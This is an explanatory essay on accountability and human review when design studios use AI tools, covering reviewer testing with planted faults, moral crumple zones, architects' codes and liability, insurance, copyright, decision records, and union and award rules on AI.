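A review gate that meets all these conditions may still fail. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other part of the process, including its timing, effectiveness and ways of failing. Most studios check the AI's output but assume that the human review is effective.

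MIT Solve checked its AI tool by having people review 80 proposals that the tool had passed or failed. They agreed with 70 of the decisions, or 87.5%. If the 80 were a random sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 93%. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed a proposal that people would have failed, which MIT Solve considers safer than the reverse. The other two were proposals that the tool had rejected, too few to show how often it wrongly rejects proposals. MIT Solve also does not say whether the reviewers already knew the tool's decisions, which could have raised the agreement.

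A studio can test a reviewer by planting faults and counting how many the reviewer finds. Suppose AI has translated 200 signs for the hospital, and an interpreter must approve them. A second interpreter puts a believable mistake into each of 20 signs, such as a word that means "outpatients" in one country and "emergency" in another. The reviewing interpreter knows that the studio sometimes does this, but not when or where.

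Suppose the interpreter finds 14 of the 20 faults, a rate of 70%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the studio can't tell whether the interpreter misses half the mistakes or about one in seven. Suppose the interpreter also finds seven real mistakes. At a 70% detection rate, there were probably about ten, which leaves three on the signs. Across the whole confidence interval, the number left could be anything from one to eight, and chance variation in the seven widens that range further, so the hospital would be wise to pay for a second reading.

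Planting more faults narrows the range, but only slowly. If the studio repeated the exercise on four projects and its reviewers found 56 of 80 faults, the range would shrink to between 59% and 79%. The studio should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every sign will find every planted fault.

The planted faults have to resemble real ones. Spelling mistakes are easy to add and easy to find, so they would overstate the reviewer's skill. A test with many faults can also overstate it, since people probably look harder when they keep finding things. When faults are rare, reviewers may look less carefully, and this problem is likely to grow as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI makes it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check it. A few planted faults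 in each batch give the reviewer something to find. The second interpreter must keep a list of them and confirm that they are all gone before the file goes to the sign maker.

This method only works when people agree on what counts as a fault, so it can't directly test a choice about beauty or identity. The studio can still test whether the AI's recommendation influences that choice. It could show a reviewer ten pairs of concepts that the team considers equally good, with one concept in each pair labelled "recommended by AI" at random. The reviewer should know beforehand that some labels in the studio's tests are false. If the label has no influence, the reviewer will pick the labelled concept about five times. Seven would be weak evidence of influence, since chance alone produces seven or more about 17% of the time. Chance produces nine or more only about 1% of the time, so if the reviewer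 picks that many, the studio should hide the AI's recommendations until its reviewers have chosen.

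## Signing off the work and answering for it

A studio can follow its review process properly and still not know who is responsible when a mistake gets through. Suppose an AI tool works from a hospital's floor plan and proposes a sign pointing left to the emergency department, along the shortest corridor. A designer checks the lettering and contrast. The hospital's project manager approves the sign in a file with sixty others. Neither knows that the corridor doors lock at 8 p.m., because the floor plan doesn't show it. One night a man with chest pains follows the sign and finds the doors locked.

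The question "Who was responsible?" can mean who decided, who must answer for the result, or who is legally liable. People decide when they know there is a choice, could choose differently and have a reason for what they choose. They answer for a result when they have to explain it to the people it affected and put it right. They are liable when a court can make them pay, which depends on the contract, the care they owed and the country they work in.

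At the hospital, nobody decided to send patients through that corridor at night. The designer was checking whether people could read the sign, and the project manager assumed somebody had checked the route. The chief executive will probably have to answer to the patient, although she never saw the sign. Liability could fall on the studio, the hospital or both. Employers usually pay for their employees' negligence, so the designer may owe nothing, but she could still lose her job.

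A person can also make a decision without having to answer for it or pay if it is wrong. If a junior designer had asked about the doors and moved the arrow, the decision would have been hers. Her director would still have answered to the hospital, and the studio or its insurer would have paid if she had been wrong.

The software maker's share of the liability is also unclear. Fagan and Watts (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Architect*, ask whether the user or the developer is liable when an AI tool wrongly reports that a design complies with UK regulations. Contracts may not settle this, because none of the construction industry's standard templates allocates liability for AI, according to Legal 500's *Addressing The AI Liability Gap In Construction Contracts* (2026).

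A rule that a named person must approve every sign wouldn't make that person ask about the doors.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when a system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator instead protects the technology and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

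One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank the operators used to estimate it stayed full. Two days earlier, a worker had left other valves closed after a test, and no indicator showed that either. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

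Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to explanations that leave out the designers, managers and regulators who limited what the operators could see and do. She sees the same risk for the safety driver of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible manslaughter charges.

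A studio creates a moral crumple zone when it names a signatory without giving that person time or authority. Suppose the hospital's project manager received the sixty-one signs at four o'clock, and the sign maker was due to start the next morning. After the accident, his signature is easy to find, but nobody signed for the schedule, the incomplete floor plan or the decision to buy the tool. If the hospital replaces him and keeps the same process, his successor will probably miss the next locked door.

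Reviewers can also use the idea as an excuse. A reviewer who had two days, the right information and the power to reject the work, but didn't look at it, deserves much of the blame. To tell an excuse from a fair defense, an investigator has to ask what the reviewer could have known and done at the time. Operators in a nuclear accident have minutes to react, but a studio sets its review dates weeks ahead, so it has less excuse for giving a reviewer too little time.

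One remedy is for the director who sets the deadline to sign as well, stating how long the reviewer will have and confirming that the reviewer may stop the order. A reviewer who doesn't get that time should be able to refuse to sign without being penalised for the delay.

### What binds an architect in the UK

Architecture is a useful case because mistakes can kill people and there is a legal register of those qualified to practise. In the UK, only people registered with the Architects Registration Board (ARB) may call themselves architects, although others may design buildings. ARB's *The Architects Code* (2025) sets six standards: honesty and integrity, public interest, competence, professional practice, communication and collaboration, and respect. It replaced the 2017 code on 1 September 2025 and binds every registered architect. The examples given for meeting each standard are not mandatory,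 but an architect who departs from them may have to explain why.

The Code doesn't mention AI, but several of its examples apply to work done with AI. Architects should work within the limits of their competence, have enough resources and capacity, and keep accurate records of their work and decisions. An architect who approved two hundred AI-checked details in an hour would find it hard to show that they had enough capacity for the work. The example on supervision fits less well, because it covers "people they engage", not software. Still, it would be odd to supervise a human assistant closely and leave an AI tool doing the same work unsupervised.

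According to ARB's *Architects Code* web page, breaking a standard doesn't automatically lead to disciplinary proceedings, but it counts against the architect in an investigation. ARB can also find misconduct even when an architect hasn't clearly breached the Code's wording, so the lack of any mention of AI in the Code doesn't protect architects.

ARB publishes guidance to go with the Code. Two papers to ARB's board, *Code of Conduct Guidance* (Howard, 2025) and *Code of Conduct* (Howard, 2026), list eleven topics for this guidance, including insurance, building safety and mentoring, but not AI. In the 2026 consultation, one suggested example for the leadership guidance was about balancing AI with recognising the value of staff. Surveyors, by contrast, have had a professional standard on AI since March 2026 (RICS, *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, 2026).

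Some of ARB's guidance is relevant to moral crumple zones. Under the revised text on building safety, an architect's responsibilities depend partly on their role and how much control or influence they have. Under the 2025 guidance, architects should state in their terms with the client who is in control of the work. One respondent said that architects aren't always in control. If an architect isn't in control, naming them gives the client someone to blame who may not have been able to prevent the problem.

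RIBA's AI reports are surveys and don't set rules. Croft and Benz (2026), in *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence*, report that 74% of practices now use AI, but only 19% have a written AI policy. Of those using AI, 40% use it to check compliance with standards and regulations. If these figures all count practices, about 30% of all practices check compliance with AI, and at least 10% of all practices do so without a written AI policy.

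RIBA said in July 2026 that it would develop a policy on responsible use of AI that year, along with an AI supplement to its Plan of Work, the standard sequence of stages for a building project (CIC, *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture*, 2026). The supplement could matter more in practice, because it could tie each check to the stage where someone needs to make it.

### Sealed drawings in the United States

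The American Institute of Architects' *Guidance for the Responsible Use of AI by Architecture and Design Firms* (2025), which is also advisory, tells architects that they remain accountable for everything they produce with AI and that qualified professionals must review all its output. It asks firms to assign oversight of AI tools to particular people and to tell clients when and how they use AI. It sets no minimum time for the review. A firm that generates two hundred facades to keep one would have little reason to check the other 199, so the requirement to review all output is probably too strict for early ideas and gives firms too little guidance on final drawings.

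States license architects and set the binding rules. An architect seals drawings to certify responsible control over them. NCARB's *Rules of Conduct*, a model from the national council of state licensing boards, define responsible control as the control and detailed knowledge that architects ordinarily have while technical documents are being prepared. Iowa's rules allow architects to seal only work that is under their direct supervisory control and of which they have direct professional knowledge (Iowa Legislature, 2025). Separate provisions cover licensed consultants' work.

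Under Alabama's rule (*Ala. Admin. Code r. 100-X-7-.05*), an architect who reviews and corrects documents after others have prepared them has not exercised responsible control, with exceptions such as some standard building designs by another registered architect. The rule was written for human colleagues, so it doesn't settle whether an AI system counts among the "others". But its reasoning applies to AI work too, because a person who sees only the finished drawings may not know which alternatives were dropped or what assumptions the design relies on.

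This test is stricter than a review gate. An architect who sets the fire strategy, corrects the tool's inputs and checks the layout as it develops has a good claim to responsible control, much stronger than that of an architect who only reads the finished drawings, even carefully. These rules don't specify how many times an architect must step in, and an AI agent may make hundreds of small choices between two checks.

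Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026) gives an invented example of how sign-off could go wrong. An AI model, asked for the fire rating of a building's frame, combines the base building code with another jurisdiction's amendment and cites a provision that doesn't exist in the local edition. The architect sees the conclusion, never reads the provision and seals the drawings. Nobody had the job of tracing the citation, and that omission is realistic.

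| Document | Who must follow it | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Six standards in the Code of ARB | Every architect on the UK register | Competence, care and the public interest; no specific AI rule |
| Examples and guidance from ARB | Nobody, but architects may have to justify departing from them | Enough capacity, records of decisions, insurance |
| RIBA's 2026 AI report, as described by Croft and Benz | Nobody | Nothing; it is a survey |
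| Guidance from AIA | Nobody; it is advice to members and firms | Qualified review of all AI output |
| Model rules from NCARB | Architects where a state has adopted them | Control and detailed knowledge during preparation |
| Alabama Administrative Code | Architects sealing work under Alabama's rules | More than review after the work is done |
| Rules from the Iowa Legislature | Architects licensed in Iowa | Direct knowledge and direct supervisory control |

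Regulators have been slower to write rules specifically for AI. Construction Specifier's *Architecture board weighs in on AI use in the profession* reports that 150 members of US licensing boards, meeting in June 2024, agreed that an architect must remain in control of sealed work and accountable for it, but disagreed on other points. Minutes in the California Architects Board's *Board Meeting* (2026) papers show that the board was still considering AI's benefits and risks in November 2025.

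Since 1 October 2026, an act of the Maryland General Assembly (2026) has required officials to verify the seal and licence with the architect who signed the documents before they process a permit. This should help catch stolen or forged seals, but it doesn't show whether the architect read the drawings before sealing them.

### Professional indemnity insurance

Professional indemnity insurance pays for legal defence and compensation when a client claims that a designer's negligence caused a loss. The Code lists adequate cover as an example of good practice. The version of ARB's 2025 guidance that Howard put to its board sets a minimum of £250,000 for each claim, although large projects need far more.

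A claim falls under the insurance policy in force when it is made. Suppose an architect uses AI on a building in 2026, the insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2027 and the client claims in 2028. The architect would still be liable but may have no cover, even though the 2026 policy would have paid. The guidance tells architects to warn former clients if new exclusions could affect their claims. Nine of the 18 respondents to the consultation, including an insurance association, called this impractical because it could mean contacting clients from as long as 30 years ago.

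AI may also lead to several claims at once. Suppose a tool misreads the same rule on four projects and each client claims £200,000. Cover of £250,000 for each claim could pay the full £800,000, less any excess, unless the insurer argued that the four claims had one cause and treated them as one. Aggregate cover of £250,000 would pay no more than that for the whole year. ARB's guidance accepts aggregate cover for fire safety and cladding because architects have struggled to buy anything better. A wrong compliance check in these areas could do serious harm.

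It isn't clear how often insurers exclude AI errors from architects' policies. Architects in RIBA's research doubted whether their insurance would cover such errors, according to Croft and Benz. In the United States, many property and casualty insurers have issued AI exclusions for policies renewing from 1 January 2026, Legal 500 reports, but a firm's professional policy may have different terms. Captive International's *AI mistakes identified as biggest new PI risk for businesses* (2026) reports that 41% of respondents to a survey by the insurance firm Everywhen named AI mistakes as the biggest professional indemnity risk. The survey measured concern rather than claims, and Everywhen benefits from that concern.

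Insurance could nevertheless become one of the strictest limits on AI in architecture. ARB's guidance says that architects should not do work that their insurance policy excludes completely. If an insurer refused to cover AI-assisted fire calculations, an architect following the guidance would have to do them without AI or find another insurer, even if the Code said nothing about AI.

A contract can widen the gap. Legal 500 suggests a clause making whoever uses AI pay for losses caused by the AI's errors, on the principle that the party who controls a risk should bear it. That is fair when a studio chooses a tool and skips the checks, but less fair when the fault is in the vendor's software and a competent check would have missed it. Before signing, the studio should ask its broker whether its insurance covers this liability, because some policies exclude liabilities that a firm takes on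 only by contract.

### Copyright and human authorship

Copyright in the United States requires a human author, which may also affect whether a studio owns what AI helped to make. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because Thaler had named no human author, the court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute.

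In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the tools then available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result to make them its author. A person can have copyright in their own work where it remains visible in the output, in a creative selection or arrangement of AI material, and in creative changes to that material. The Office decides case by case, and a court could disagree with it.

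In the UK, a work generated by computer without a human author can still have copyright for 50 years under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The Act treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author. Courts have said little about who that would be with generative AI, or whether such a work would count as original. The government has also consulted on abolishing the protection, so a studio would be unwise to rely on it for a logo it hopes to license for decades.

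Authorship and accountability are different tests. Suppose the designer types one prompt and AI draws the running figure on the emergency sign. In the Copyright Office's view, nobody has US copyright in the figure, but the studio must still answer for it if patients think it marks the exit. If the designer draws a map of the hospital by hand, she is its author, but she may have no say in where the hospital hangs it.

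Copyright protects creative expression, and "turn right for Emergency" on a hospital sign contains almost none. Which way the arrow points is the most important decision on the sign, but making it gives nobody copyright. Under UK law, someone could even count as the author of a computer-generated image without making any creative choices in it.

The two tests also need different evidence. The studio would keep sketches and edits to show authorship, and the reasons for the route and the results of any checks to show accountability. Sketches and edits wouldn't be enough to show accountability, because a designer could redraw the figure twenty times without asking about the doors.

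A studio can also be liable for copying when it doesn't own the image, since AI output may reproduce parts of existing works. France's national order of architects advises architects to archive their prompts as a defence against accusations of plagiarism, according to RSE Magazine's *IA responsable*, but they must still check for resemblances themselves. AIA tells firms to clarify ownership through contracts and terms of service, which can transfer copyright but can't create it where the law recognises none.

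### A decision record for one sign

In ARB's example on accurate records, the records cover decisions as well as work. Beale & Co, a law firm, expects the 2025 Code to put more emphasis on documenting professional judgement. ARBV's *Supervision of work* explains that architects' regulators in the Australian state of Victoria changed their code in 2026 so that firms clearly document who is responsible for supervision.

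For the hospital, a decision record could look like this. The people and details are invented.

| Entry | Record 14: emergency sign at the ground-floor junction |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March, 2:10 pm |
| Question | Which route should the sign show to the emergency department? |
| Options | A: left through the link corridor, 70 metres, doors locked from 8 pm to 7 am. B: right past reception, 110 metres, always open. C: an electronic sign that changes at 8 pm. |
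| AI's part | The layout tool proposed A from a floor plan without door times. It did not propose B or C. |
| Decision | B |
| Decided by | Joan Pryce, hospital site manager, who has authority to reject every option and delay the order |
| Reasons | B adds about half a minute at a slow walk. A patient who finds the doors locked could lose much more. |
| Checks | Pryce and Erik Lund, the designer, walked both routes at 9:30 pm on 2 March. A wheelchair user tested B the next morning. |
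| Disagreement | The senior emergency nurse preferred C because A is quicker by day. Pryce rejected it because a fault at night could leave the wrong arrow showing. |
| Time available | Two working days. The sign maker's slot is 10 March. |
| Not checked | Whether visitors can read the sign when the corridor is crowded |
| Review again if | The door times change or reception closes at night |

If the studio's software timestamps the record and keeps earlier versions, the record is good evidence that Pryce had a real choice before the sign went up. It shows that the team knew about the doors, rejected the AI's proposal and listened to someone who disagreed. The entries for authority and time also make it harder to turn Pryce into a moral crumple zone, because an investigator can see whether she had enough of both. If she had received the file at four o'clock with the sign maker due the next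 morning, the record would show that too.

The record can't prove that route B is safe, or that Pryce and Lund walked it attentively. Pryce might have chosen B because it was cheaper and found a better reason when she filled in the form. The record also doesn't settle liability. Legal 500 points out that a documented method is not a safe harbour, and that a missing record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the work. A record can also count against the people who wrote it. If a visitor misses the sign in a crowd, a lawyer will notice that nobody checked whether that could happen.

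That may tempt a studio to leave anything awkward out of the record, including the nurse's objection. The next designer might then propose the electronic sign again without knowing why Pryce rejected it. A studio that wants honest records should tell staff that admitting an unfinished check will not count against them, and then either finish the check or say who accepted the risk.

### When records become paperwork

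Workers at Three Mile Island also had records of their valve tests, but these were poor evidence that the valves were in the right position. According to Elish, the workers had instructions to test the valves and document the tests in a way that cut corners and saved the plant's managers time and money.

At twenty minutes each, full records for the hospital's sixty-one signs would take about 20 hours to write, and under that pressure people would copy the reasons from one sign to the next. Writing full records only for the six signs where a wrong direction could delay urgent treatment would take two hours. One line could cover a batch of routine signs, provided it listed what somebody had checked and what they had left out.

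Legal 500 suggests labelling AI-assisted documents with a sentence stating that the user has reviewed them for errors. A busy studio could put that sentence in its template, and every document would then be labelled as reviewed before anyone had opened it. An AI agent could fill in the whole record from a meeting transcript. It might summarise the options well, but reasons it composed afterwards are weak evidence of why Pryce chose B. She should write her reasons herself, even if they fit in one clumsy sentence.

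The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, has changed what it asks people to declare about their use of AI. In 2024 it asked people submitting evidence to list the AI tools they had used, the tools' sources and the dates. Haycock (2026), in *AI In Planning Casework*, reports that the Inspectorate's September 2026 guidance no longer asks for the tool's name. People must instead identify the parts where they used AI, state what checks they made and take responsibility for accuracy. If several experts contribute to a document, each one who used AI should make a declaration, because a single joint declaration is unlikely to be enough.

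This order of priorities makes sense for a design studio. The layout tool's name may help if the tool later turns out to have a fault, but the hospital can learn much more about the sign from the door times and the walk at 9:30 pm. The studio should also keep the evidence behind the record, such as the marked-up floor plan, so that someone can check what Pryce wrote.

The studio can quickly check whether the records have become a formality by picking one at random each week and speaking to the person named in it. Pryce, for example, should be able to describe the option she rejected and what would have changed her mind without looking at the form. If she can't, she may have forgotten, so one failure proves little. If several people can't explain decisions they signed a few days earlier, the studio has probably been collecting signatures from people who didn't make the decisions.

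## Limits already set by industry rules and contracts

When a studio sets its own limits on AI, outside rules may already cover part of the job. Suppose the hospital hires an agency to make a television commercial for its new emergency department, in which an AI-generated nurse leads a patient, played by a digital copy of a real actor, to the department. The agency's industry body may expect a person to review the work, and a designer's professional code may require her to tell the hospital about the AI. The actor may have the right to refuse, and to be paid if he agrees. In the EU, viewers may have a right to a label disclosing the use of AI.

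The agency could follow all of these rules and still show the nurse taking the corridor that locks at 8 p.m. Most of the rules govern disclosure, consent, pay or credit. Only a few cover who makes creative decisions, and the ones written for designers have no stated penalty.

### Who has the final say

In commercial design, the closest thing to a rule about who decides is the AI Standards that BIMA, the British digital industry body, issued in August 2026. Under the first of six standards, "Human first, and last", BIMA tells members to put "mandatory human review gates" at concept development, pre-production and final delivery. It also asks them to consider giving AI-assisted projects a human lead with "clear authority to override or reject AI-generated work", and to record the lead's decisions in the project files.

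The gates are "mandatory" only in the sense that an agency would impose them on its own staff. BIMA presents the standards as a blueprint to help members reflect on their practice, and it names no penalty for an agency without gates. The advice about a human lead is weaker still, because BIMA asks agencies only to consider appointing one.

The gates also start rather late. The square would already have been missing from the inputs when the London studio reached the first one, and a human lead's power to reject the facades would have helped only if the lead noticed the omission. BIMA suggests a session without AI in which people from several disciplines critique the brief. This might have helped earlier, but it is also optional.

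BIMA argues for human control mainly on commercial grounds. It warns that members who use the same tools will get roughly the same ideas, which weakens a client's brand, and it cites the University of Montreal finding that the most creative people still outperform AI. This argument depends on people staying ahead of AI, so a better model could undermine it. The case for having someone who can answer to the client would still hold with a better model, but BIMA gives it less space.

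BIMA says agencies should run experiments with control groups and random assignment to find out whether AI helps them, and calls anything less "dabbling". The advice is sound but hard for a small agency to follow. An agency with twelve campaigns a year could use AI on six of them, chosen at random. With groups that small, the difference would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations for the agency to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than twice the gain the three-person teams got from early access to AI.

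RGD, the Canadian association of Registered Graphic Designers, has a firmer rule, but only for its own volunteers. Committee members must get their chair's clearance before they use AI for research or an accessibility audit, and they must "not proceed" with using it to summarise or interpret financial data. The rule specifies the task and the person to ask, so volunteers can quickly tell what it allows. However, the chair approves the use of the tool, not the result, and may never see what an AI audit missed.

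In 2023, after a strike, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) won binding contract terms on the use of AI in film and television writing. AI cannot count as a writer, and its output cannot count as literary material. A company cannot make a writer use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the company's consent. The company must also tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. All these protections continue until 1 May 2030 under a new agreement (WGA, 2026), which members ratified in April by 4,282 votes to 456.

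Each side can therefore stop a writer's use of AI, which is more than any design code in this section offers. The agreement protects the writer's work, credit and pay, but it does not give the writer control over the story. An executive can still decide that the detective dies in the second episode, and the writer has to write the scene or leave. A similar rule for designers could guarantee that a person draws a hospital's signs but still let whoever controls the budget decide the route.

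### What designers must tell their clients

RGD shares a code of ethics with two other Canadian bodies, Design Professionals of Canada (DesCan) and the Société des designers graphiques du Québec (SDGQ). In April 2025, RGD announced in *AI Best Practices are being added to our Code of Ethics* (2025) that its board had approved changes to the code on AI and that members were due to ratify them that month. DesCan scheduled its own vote for 31 May (*Coming Soon*, 2025).

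The changes were added to the code. The French edition that RGD publishes includes them among its numbered provisions, and RGD's *Code of Ethics* (2025) states that members of all three bodies must abide by the code's rules. A published text is weaker evidence of adoption than the minutes of a vote, but a client would cite the published text in a complaint.

The code separates binding rules from best practices, but members who read only the announcement could confuse the two for three of the four changes. According to the announcement, designers "should" disclose when and how they use AI, but transparency about AI is now a binding rule. The announcement also said that designers "must" make sure clients understand their rights in work made with generative AI, and that teachers "must" cover the subject with students. The code lists both as best practices.

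The rule on disclosure is also vaguer than the announcement. In translation, a member who brings AI into their practice promises to be transparent about its use. It does not specify when to tell the client, or how much. A designer might comply by stating on her website that the studio uses AI in parts of its process. The hospital would not learn from that statement whether AI had proposed the route to the emergency department.

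RGD's *New Joint Statement on AI-Generation and Copyright* (2025), which holds that AI should "augment, not replace" the creator, includes better wording that members may adapt. In the model text, designers promise their clients that they will explain how and why they use AI, including its purpose, limitations and possible effects. This disclosure helps most when it covers a limitation the client can act on. For example, if the designer told the hospital that the layout tool works from a floor plan and has no data on door times, the site manager might well remember the locked corridor.

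Requiring designers to fully disclose their use of AI doesn't reserve any decision for a person. A designer who lets AI choose the design route, the wording and the colours complies with the transparency rule as long as she tells the client. She may still break other rules, such as the duty to act in the client's best interests, but she could break them just as easily by making careless choices herself.

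Another new rule can stop a designer from using a tool at all. Members promise not to "knowingly" use tools that rely on copyrighted material without the creators' permission or without fair payment to them. Read strictly, this rules out any image generator trained on unlicensed work, even for a rough sketch that nobody outside the studio will see. The word "knowingly" weakens the rule, because a designer who never asks how a vendor trained its model is less likely to break it than one who asks. It is also unclear whether permission without payment is enough.

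The code gives RGD some means of enforcing these promises. Members must, as far as the law allows, hand over documents and electronic records when a grievance or discipline committee asks for them. RGD says that clients, employers, students and the public can use the complaints procedure in its by-laws. In the United States, breaking a mandatory Rule in the American Institute of Architects' *2026 Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2026) is also grounds for discipline.

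### Consent and pay in advertising

Rules on consent are stricter than those on disclosure, because the person asked can refuse. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and other performers, negotiated the most detailed consent rules. Its contracts distinguish a digital replica, which copies a real performer's voice or likeness, from a synthetic performer, which generative AI creates without copying anyone in particular. In the hospital's commercial, the patient is a digital replica and the nurse is a synthetic performer.

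SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract requires a performer's consent before anyone creates a replica of them, and informed consent again before the replica gives a performance. Each such use costs 1.5 times the normal session fee, plus holding and use fees. The contract also prohibits training AI on the performer's data without consent.

There is no actor who can consent to the use of the synthetic nurse, so the contract requires a payment instead. If at least one human also has a principal role on camera, the producer must pay 1.5 session fees within 30 days of the first broadcast, plus pension and health contributions (DLA Piper, 2025). SAG-AFTRA says it aims to remove the economic advantage of synthetic performers.

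This probably removes only part of the advantage. Suppose a session fee is $800. The agency would owe $1,200 for the nurse, $400 more than for a human actor's session. But if using a human actor would have added $5,000 for a studio, a make-up artist and a second day of filming, the agency still saves $4,600. The contract raises the cost of the choice but still allows it, and does not govern where the nurse walks.

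### Consent in film and television

SAG-AFTRA's current film and television agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members ratified it with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily. It builds on terms from 2023, which the union's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains. The employer owns a replica it makes from an actor's work but cannot use it without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment.

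According to another SAG-AFTRA guide for performers, that consent counts only if the producer gives a "reasonably specific description" of the planned use. Minor changes are exempt. SAG-AFTRA also tells members that a producer may refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica, which weakens the right. A star can probably refuse and keep the part, but an actor with two lines may have to accept the scan to get the job.

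The 2026 agreement closes several gaps, including one concerning rewrites, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers could already alter a performance digitally without asking the actor again, provided the result matched the work as performed, recorded or "scripted". Under the new terms, "scripted" covers only a script that the actor received by the last day of filming the scene. If a producer decides during editing that a character should confess, a script written after filming no longer justifies altering the actor's lip movements to add the confession without asking again.

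Other changes follow the replica further from the set:

- For productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027, a producer will need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language, which the previous contract allowed without it.
- During a strike, producers can't use a replica to do work that needs consent and that the actor could have refused.
- A replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan, now has the same protection as a scanned one.
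- A producer who transfers a replica to another company stays responsible for it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and that owner accepts the same duties in writing.

Producers must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but they don't have to volunteer what it is. An actor who wants to judge whether the request is reasonable has to ask, and an actor with a small part may not feel able to.

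These terms give performers a good deal of control over their own faces and voices, which sometimes changes the work. If an actor refuses to let a replica be used in a scene, the director has to film the scene with the actor or cut it. The terms do not affect lighting, costumes or sets, because these do not involve anyone's likeness.

### When a synthetic performer may take a role

SAG-AFTRA's rule on synthetic performers comes closer to limiting a creative choice. The film and television agreement defines a "Synthetic" as an AI-made figure that gives the clear impression of being a natural performer but is not recognizable as a particular person, is not voiced by a human, and fills a role for which the producer has hired no natural performer. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and declare that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role that a person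 would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production.

A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer has to notify the union, bargain with it and prove that the synthetic adds significant value, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* explains. The synthetic must add that value compared with a digital replica as well as an ordinary performance. For example, an ordinary performance couldn't show a character aging eighty years in a single shot, but a replica of a consenting actor might. If it could, the synthetic would fail the test.

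TheWrap calls the phrase very subjective, and the agents' summary does not define it. A producer could claim that a synthetic adds value because audiences are curious about it, or because it can work in forty languages. It is also unclear whether a lower cost counts as value to the production. If it did, nearly any synthetic might pass. That would defeat the purpose, so an arbitrator would have good reason to read the phrase more narrowly.

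The union can take violations of the studios' promise about synthetic performers to arbitration, even though the promise looks weak because it describes an intention. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the promise is part of a memorandum of understanding. Damages are not necessarily limited to what a human performer would have earned, which could matter a lot. Suppose a synthetic saves a producer $200,000 and an actor would have cost $50,000. If damages stopped at $50,000, the producer could break the rule, pay the damages and still be $150,000 ahead.

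Both unions obtained much weaker terms on training. When a company licenses writers' scripts to train a commercial generative AI system, it must notify the WGA, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. SAG-AFTRA gets a similar notice when a producer is paid for licensing performances to an unaffiliated company that is training a publicly available system. These provisions don't let either union veto the licence. SAG-AFTRA's wording appears not to cover a studio that trains a private model for its own use.

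### What can win an Oscar

Unlike a contract, an award rule binds only those who want a chance at the prize. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), announced on 1 May, apply to films with a qualifying cinema release in 2026. A role is eligible for an acting award only if it appears in the film's legal billing and was "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". Screenplays "must be human-authored". The Academy can ask filmmakers for more information about their use of generative AI and about human authorship.

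The previous year's rules were looser. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* introduced the principle that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of nomination. Voters were to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026) reports that this approach still applies to AI in post-production effects.

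Film design gets less protection than acting or writing. The Academy's list of changes for 2026 does not require a human to design the sets or costumes. Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, point out that the rules do not ban AI and leave voters to decide whether people substantially drove a film's creative direction.

Academy voters can't easily judge whether a designer chose a direction first or picked from whatever AI produced, because a finished film, like a rejection rate, doesn't show this. The Academy's right to ask questions would help if the filmmakers had kept dated sketches and notes. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the word of people who want a nomination.

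The term "human-authored" has a similar problem. It clearly excludes a script that AI wrote alone. It is less clear whether it excludes a script in which a writer rewrote every line of an AI draft but kept the plot, which may be the larger creative decision.

### Labels under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is legislation, so it binds companies that belong to no industry body and have signed no union contract. Its duties take effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Transparency of AI-generated content*, a guide by the law firm Ashurst. Providers, the companies that put generative AI systems on the market, must ensure that machines can detect the output as artificial. Deployers, who use those systems, must disclose deepfakes and some text about matters of public interest. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or, for a larger company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is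 higher.

The agency that makes the hospital's commercial is a deployer. A deepfake is AI-generated or altered image, sound or video that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. The commercial probably counts as a deepfake because it copies an actor, but an AI-drawn arrow on a sign would not. The duty is lighter for works that are obviously artistic or fictional, but an advertisement for a real hospital, filmed to look like its real corridors, would be hard to classify that way.

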